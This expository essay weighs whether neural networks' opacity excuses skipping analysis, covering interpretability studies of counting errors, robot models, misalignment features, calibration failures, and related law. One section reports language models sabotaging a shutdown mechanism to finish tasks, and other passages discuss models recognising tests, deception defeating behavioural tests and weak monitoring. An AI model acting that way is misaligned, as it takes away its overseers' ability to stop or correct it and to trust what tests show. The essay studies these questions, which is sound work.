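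However, a growing gap is weak evidence of suppression, because the gap can grow without the right answer falling. If the right answer stays at 0.30 while the wrong one rises from 0.35 to 0.60, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30.

As a further check, Datta and colleagues used activation patching. The clean prompt was "The number of a's in apple is", and the corrupted prompt changed the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both, which changed the correct count from 1 to 2, 2 or 0 respectively. Restoring clean attention outputs usually recovered less than 5 per cent of the logit difference, and the small effects were scattered over many layers. No head specialised in carrying letter information. One head in a late layer of Qwen2.5-3B had an effect of −10 to −15 per cent, which the researchers took as support for late suppression.

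The study patched only pairs in which the model preferred the right answer on the clean prompt, so the patching examined successes, whereas the logit lens examined failures. A head that lowers the right answer's score also isn't necessarily faulty, since GPT-2 has such heads, called Negative Name Movers, and still completes names correctly. The study gave an explanation but didn't try a repair.

### Removing the suspected suppressor

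If a late component suppresses the right count, removing it should restore the count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tried this on a related task, counting how often "apple" appears in a list. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, although probes could recover the right number from its activations. With the logit lens, the top-ranked number was 12 before the feed-forward network of layer 14 and 8 after it.

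With that network's output set to zero, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and its answer for lists of 12 and 15 words changed from 8 to 16. Venkatesh describes the network as overwriting a correct count, but before the network, the lens showed 12 for every tested length from 8 to 15. A probe could find the count at that point, but the output matrix would not have decoded it correctly.

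In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of a late feed-forward network with an average gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words but not for 10, 12 or 15. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces corrected the count for ten words in this model but not in the smaller one.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested whether a repair carries over between models that make the same mistake. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5 per cent of lists of eleven, which it usually counted as twelve. Gemma-2-27B also tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. In all seven models tested, probes recovered the right count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases where the model answered wrongly, compared with about 7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels.

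Multiplying the output of a late feed-forward network by −0.5 corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma. In Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182, so testing only the answers that were originally wrong would have made a harmful edit look useful.

Prompting the model to list the items before giving the number was a much better repair, and it needed no access to the model's internals. Accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent in the three models tested.

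### A repair that only partly confirms its diagnosis

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposed a different cause. The output matrix has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. In several models, the directions that encode a count were nearly perpendicular to the rows for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Cosines this small are expected by chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016.

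Retraining the rows for the digits 1 to 9 tests whether they cause the counting errors. In Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent when the model could choose only among digits, but accuracy was 0 per cent when it generated text freely.

Garcia then trained a small addition to the query and value weights of the attention heads, which raised accuracy in free generation from 7.2 to 83.1 per cent. This is a real repair, but it doesn't establish what caused the fault, because training on counting problems could improve counting whatever had been wrong. In layer 2, the count direction was still almost at right angles to the digit rows after training (average cosine 0.0070, compared with 0.0089 before), so a model can count well despite this misalignment in an early layer. The change was clearer in the last layer, where the right digit's logit-lens rank among all tokens rose from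 around 55,000th to typically first.

### Robots and their instructions

Some robots run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a common fault in which the robot ignores the instruction and repeats a familiar action for the scene. The suspected cause is a shortcut learned in training, where the model could predict the movement from the images alone if a scene nearly always came with the same task.

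*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* tested whether language affects the movements at all in two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
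- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They patched attention outputs in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the error relative to the demonstrated movement.

The instruction did affect the computation. Reversing directions had some of the largest effects in both models, and deleting the instruction also had a strong effect. But in GR00T, naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym, even though an absent object makes the task impossible.

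In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in early layers, near those that bring in information from the instruction. Gradient estimates agreed closely with real patching in this model (r = 0.946), so this map of the effects is fairly trustworthy. The estimates failed in π0.5, so an engineer would have to rely on real patches there. Reversed directions barely changed the overall pattern of GR00T's activations despite their large effect on movement, so an engineer comparing activations without patching would have missed them.

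These results show influence but not understanding, because the researchers always compared the movement with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a robot that obeys will have a large error, and so will a confused one. The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, a negative value means restoring the clean activation reduced the error, but the researchers explain negative values in late layers as cases where corruption may have helped.

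The paper also cites an experiment by Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang in which robot models given no instruction behaved almost normally once they received the visual activations from a normal run. Both findings can be true, because an instruction can change the computation without determining whether the robot completes a familiar task. Letting the robot act on changed instructions would test this directly, but the patching study used only recorded data and offered an explanation without running that test.

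*When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a repair that predicts the arm's movement with and without the instruction, then amplifies the difference. For example, if the arm would move 10 centimetres without the instruction and 8 with it, doubling the difference gives a movement of 6 centimetres. The paper reports gains of up to 15.5 per cent. The method works only if the instruction has some effect on the movement, and the patching results suggest that it does.

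### Features behind harmful completions

OpenAI trained a model to give inaccurate health information, and it then behaved badly on unrelated topics. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause among features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, typically about 2 million at OpenAI. Each direction is a feature, also called a latent, and many features respond to recognisable topics.

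An earlier OpenAI method looked for features whose activations differed most between the model before and after the harmful training. A feature can change without causing the bad behaviour, however, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing used gradients instead. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one harmful and one acceptable, that the model had written for the same prompts. For each feature and completion, they computed

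δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at a prompt token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the completion is likely. This is attribution patching with an average as the replacement value.

Suppose the activation is 3 above average along d, and the gradient along d is −0.2 for the harmful completion and 0.1 for the acceptable one. The attributions are then 0.6 and −0.3, and their difference of 0.9 suggests that the feature favours the harmful completion. The researchers averaged these differences over tokens and pairs and kept the 100 highest-ranked features.

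To check the ranking, they steered models with each feature, either adding its direction to a well-behaved model's activations or subtracting it from the misaligned model's. GPT-5 graded the new completions. Compared with the 100 features that had the largest activation differences, more of these 100 features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They also steered with random features to measure how much change to expect by chance.

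The researchers used 148 pairs to repeat the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both analyses. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned behaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent. The feature responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so they named it "provocative".

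Adding a feature shows what it can cause, which may differ from what went wrong in the original model. Adding this one made the model produce aggressive and often violent rhetoric, which a grader would mark as misaligned whatever had caused the original fault. Subtracting features from the misaligned model tests the cause more directly, and many of the top 100 reduced its bad behaviour when subtracted.

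A feature's apparent meaning is a poor guide to its importance. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found fifteen features in the smallest GPT-2 that each responded strongly to one name. Removing all fifteen still left the model correct on 98 per cent of name-completion prompts. The more selective features also tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56).

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to test their explanation but didn't develop the steering into a lasting repair. A separate OpenAI analysis, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found features that weaken after training on bad advice and linked them causally to good behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples can restore a model trained on bad advice without anyone identifying a feature first.

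### When the measurement is at fault

A faulty measurement can also lead to a wrong diagnosis if it gives a believable number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists six such failures from a research programme on why language models refuse requests.

One test checks whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies among the directions that represent moral content. It projects a direction onto a subspace built from three moral directions, and the score ranges from 0 if the direction is at right angles to the subspace to 1 if it lies inside. A low score for refusal would suggest that refusing is separate from moral content.

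As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson ran the test on moral directions left out of the subspace, which should have scored high. In OLMo-3-7B, just before the model's reply, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the random baseline of 0.557 (the 95th percentile for random directions). Because the test failed to detect moral directions there, a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

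The cause was that activations at this token vary in very few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82 ≈ 1.2. At this token the ratio was 14.7. A random direction in n dimensions typically scores about √(3/n) on a three-dimensional subspace, which is 0.45 for n = 14.7 and only 0.03 for n = 4,096. The control had therefore scored about as high as a typical random direction.

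Another analysis divided the refusal signal in OLMo-3's residual stream among the attention heads, feed-forward networks and token embeddings. The parts should add up to the whole, but their sum was 3.05 times the true value. This result passed the programme's original check, which set a minimum of 0.90 times the true value but no maximum.

Like OLMo 2, OLMo-3 normalises each block's output, and the calculation had left this step out. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. Dividing everything by three would not have been enough, because the correction also changed the feed-forward networks' share from 0.23 to 0.384. The new check rejects any ratio outside 0.90 to 1.10.

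**A patch with no room to change the output.** In Llama-3.1-8B, patching between matched harmful and harmless requests erratically raised or lowered the refusal signal, so the patch seemed broken. Reblitz-Richardson then checked the same patch on a second output, the model's moral judgement of the request, and found that it changed this judgement consistently.

Saturation was the more likely problem. The model already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests, so the patch could hardly increase refusal. The second output shows that the patch can work, but it doesn't prove that saturation caused the erratic results, since one might expect a saturated output to stay steady. Reblitz-Richardson recommends testing requests that the model refuses about half the time.

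A steering result failed a similar check. Pushing Llama's activations along a "harm" direction had appeared to switch 23 per cent of its replies between refusing and complying. A later test compared this direction with 20 random directions of the same length. The harm direction switched no replies, while some random directions switched more than half, which is why OpenAI's comparison with random features matters.

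These corrections fixed the measurements and left the models unchanged. They come from a single programme that studied four models, and each of the six failures was established on only one or two of them. The list contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many remain. One error had reached a published paper, which reported a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between late and early layers. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced the difference to about twofold. A fresh rereading after publication exposed the error, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the written checks would have caught it.

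## Whether opacity excuses skipping analysis

If carefully built tools can return believable wrong answers, and nobody can read a network's billions of weights, its builders might conclude that analysing it is a waste of time. Written out, the argument is:

1. The network is opaque.
2. Nobody can usefully analyse something opaque.
3. The network's builders therefore don't have to analyse it.

The argument that analysis can be skipped because neural networks are opaque uses "opaque" in two senses. A network is opaque in the sense that nobody can tell from its weights what procedure it follows. But that would justify skipping analysis only if it also meant that no experiment on the network would reveal anything worth knowing. GPT-2's weights are unreadable, yet activation patching showed which of its heads copy the name "Mary".

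The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the builders must use the network. If they can't tell whether it is fit for a task, they can choose another kind of model or leave the task to people.

Similar excuses are older than deep learning. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a 1990s warning by Helen Nissenbaum that people had stopped worrying about software bugs because they considered them inevitable, and that they blamed the computer when something went wrong.

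### Opacity, secrecy, complexity and lack of effort

New York City assigns students to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report that officials don't disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrets and a fear that parents would game the system. Secrecy prevents parents from examining an algorithm that officials can examine themselves.

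Companies can easily present secrecy about their language models as opacity. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) points out that a company knows its system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before a conversation), its training data and the criteria it used to select that data. Withholding this information is a policy decision, no matter how little anyone understands the weights.

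Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, notes that airliners are extremely complex, yet their makers still give robust guarantees of safety. They can do this without anyone understanding the whole aircraft at once, because they start from properties that must always hold. For example, moving a control must always move the matching surface on the wing, so they fit several actuators so that the others still work if one fails.

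Sometimes a system is opaque because its builders haven't tried to understand it. Kroll describes teams that apply a learning algorithm to data without considering what the result should capture, and calls the resulting inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". He says the same of systems whose results nobody can reproduce, since computers are deterministic and engineers can record what they did. This criticism is a little strict for large training runs, where thousands of chips may add numbers in a varying order and so round them differently, but it is fair when a team didn't save its random seed.

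We can tell these obstacles apart by imagining a competent outsider with full access and plenty of time. Access would remove secrecy immediately, and the outsider could gradually work through the complexity and do the analysis that others had neglected. Whatever they still couldn't explain is opaque in the proper sense. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* observes that many systems use decision trees or other simple models instead of neural networks, so the outsider could explain those systems completely.

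### A network that followed the grass

In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while the network learned to match his steering to the camera images, then let it drive. One day, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

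Pomerleau couldn't tell from the weights why the network failed at the bridge. He found the cause by testing its responses to many different images, which showed that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. Today this would be called a shortcut, and researchers later tested X-ray classifiers in much the same way, by adding and removing hospital tags.

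This is a counterexample to the second premise, and the finding was useful because it suggests training on roads without verges. But Pomerleau had a clue, since he saw the network fail at a place that looked unusual.

### A model that seemed to resist shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this in a similar environment, mostly by changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning.

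The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem, it received a message that the next request would shut it down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* counts a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
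|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, and shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

The 93 per cent of failures in the first version included many attempts to submit answers early or save work, not just sabotage. In the second version, the model reasoned before each failure about finishing the task or at least not losing progress. The last two versions best separate the explanations. A drive for self-preservation should make the model resist more when it faces permanent replacement, and still resist sometimes when no task is left to finish, but neither happened.

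The instructions that worked for Gemini also removed all resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording had reduced resistance but not eliminated it, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

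Seeing no failures in 1,000 runs doesn't mean failure is impossible. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and accepts that models may have a mild preference for survival that this environment is too noisy to measure.

A commenter on the post made a more basic objection. The model had reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. A clear instruction overrode that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might be useful. This is a good reason not to treat the problem as solved, but it accepts the team's diagnosis that the model was trying to finish its task, which the team reached without measuring any activations.

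### Reasons for trusting a system

Kroll's main argument is that whoever puts a system into use has decided it is good enough for some purpose. If they had reasons, they can write them down for others to check, and Kroll calls it malpractice if they had none. So "We can't understand it" is a strange defence from someone who has already judged the system fit for use. This argument doesn't depend on any particular tool.

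He describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. One is to examine the design, including the requirements and the alternatives the builders rejected. The other is to measure inputs, outputs and outcomes. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Even if the correlation is strong, dressing well doesn't make someone creditworthy, so a proper review should reject the model.

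Measuring outcomes can also reveal a problem that isn't located in any one component. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this follows mathematically when arrest rates differ between groups and a score must mean the same for everyone. Suppose the police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of those who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested. The score then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who are not rearrested in the first group, and 8 of the 80 in the second.

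| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested and flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Not rearrested in total | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not rearrested | 40% | 10% |

The score is equally reliable in both groups by one standard, but four times as harsh on the first group by another. Activation patching wouldn't find a faulty component because there isn't one, so someone has to decide which standard matters.

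Kroll's case for examining design is weaker than his case for measuring behaviour, though, because design records show what the builders wanted, and training can produce something else. In his design notes, Pomerleau would have written that the network should follow the road, without mentioning grass. Design records are even less informative about a general-purpose language model, which has no single purpose to test it against.

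### Why builders may overstate opacity

Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people as agents of the public, and these organisations may prefer secrecy because it hides careless or self-serving choices. They give three reasons not to take at face value an organisation's claim that its algorithm is technically inscrutable: the organisation chose the opaque algorithm itself, a more explainable one is often almost as accurate, and the organisation can make useful disclosures even about an opaque one.

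They put the most stress on disclosing the error profile, which is how often the system makes each kind of mistake in each group, as in the table above. Publishing it reveals neither the code nor a way to cheat. If the profile looks suspicious, the organisation would have to justify it or disclose more, perhaps only to a regulator. They also point out that two common excuses for secrecy, that nobody can understand the model and that applicants would game it, contradict each other.

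Error profiles can be hard to obtain. A lender sees whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it rejects would have. To estimate how often it wrongly rejects applicants, it might have to approve a random sample of those it would normally turn down, and some of those loans will fail.

### The case for taking opacity seriously

The strongest evidence for the first premise comes from people who build large models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case researchers had found at most about 3 per cent.

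Amodei also explains that testing behaviour may not be enough, because a model that deceives people could behave well in a test. He compares such tests to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. Pomerleau's network couldn't recognise a test, but Gemini's output often suggested that it might be in one. In 33 per cent of its failures without advance instructions, and 89 per cent of those with them, the output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

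He nevertheless concluded that opacity was a reason for companies to analyse their models more. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. But he thought it was too early for governments to require companies to examine their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what a law should specify.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain models in terms of neurons and circuits, shouldn't be a priority. They wrote that years of effort had produced little of practical use, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may not exist for such large systems. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as other sciences study complex systems at a higher level. Their objection is to one kind of analysis, so it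 doesn't support skipping analysis altogether.

Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use models simple enough to read. She reasons that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Her best-known example uses three short rules to predict rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS. Readable models work well for tables of meaningful features, but nobody has one that can recognise photographs or write text as well as a neural network, so for those tasks the choice is between using an opaque model and using no model.

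Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably detect deception by itself and should be one safeguard among several. Additional safeguards help less if they fail for the same reasons. If three checks each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of cases. If they all fail in the same cases, such as whenever the model recognises a test, they all miss it in 20 per cent of cases, and the second and third checks add nothing.

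A bad analysis can also be worse than none. Kroll warns that a system gives explanations for its wrong answers too, and that people tend to trust answers from a machine. An engineer who has seen a sensible heat map may stop looking for faults. Experts can make this mistake too, as they did when uncalibrated tools produced false results about refusals. But skipping the analysis doesn't prevent false assurance, because people who use an untested system usually assume someone has tested it.

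### An analysis that couldn't rule the problem out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes almost 70 pages to analysing misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. It also claims that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing evidence from earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour.

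Each of these four arguments alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail only for different reasons. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both the tests of the current models and the experience with earlier ones.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would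 have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they didn't test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

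The analysis was worth doing even though a company with a large interpretability team still couldn't settle the question. Without it, nobody would have known which part of the safety case the conclusion relied on most, and that affects what people should do next. If the risk is low mainly because the models lack certain abilities, the conclusion stops applying when a more capable model arrives, and someone has to repeat the assessment. If monitoring is weak, Anthropic knows what to improve.

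### What regulators and courts require

US lenders who refuse someone credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to give those reasons. According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the duty applied even if the lender itself couldn't accurately identify the reasons. On this reading, opacity is a reason not to use a model. Amodei likewise mentions mortgages as a field where the law prevents the use of opaque models.

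The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The circular only interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, so withdrawing it repealed neither. Lenders still have to give reasons, but they can no longer point to official guidance on how the duty applies to complex models.

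The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The court decided that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interests against the company's. This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to disclose different things to different audiences.

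A lender can produce the kind of explanation the court described by changing an applicant's data and running the model again. Suppose the model refuses someone with an income of 30,000 euros and three late payments. If it would still refuse them with an income of 40,000 but accept them with no late payments, the late payments are a reason for the refusal. An attribution score is a less safe basis for an explanation, given the proof that complete and linear attribution methods can't reliably show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

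Neither the US duty nor the EU ruling requires anyone to know what each weight does. A general duty to explain networks fully would be a mistake, because at present it would rule out every large network or encourage builders to invent explanations. The duty that withstands the objections is to test a system on the inputs it will receive and on altered ones, to check the tools on cases with known answers, and to report how often the system failed and what the tests couldn't rule out. How much testing is enough depends on the possible harm. Kroll compares this to medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but must still meet a standard of care. For a network that steers a vehicle, that standard would include testing it on roads without grass.
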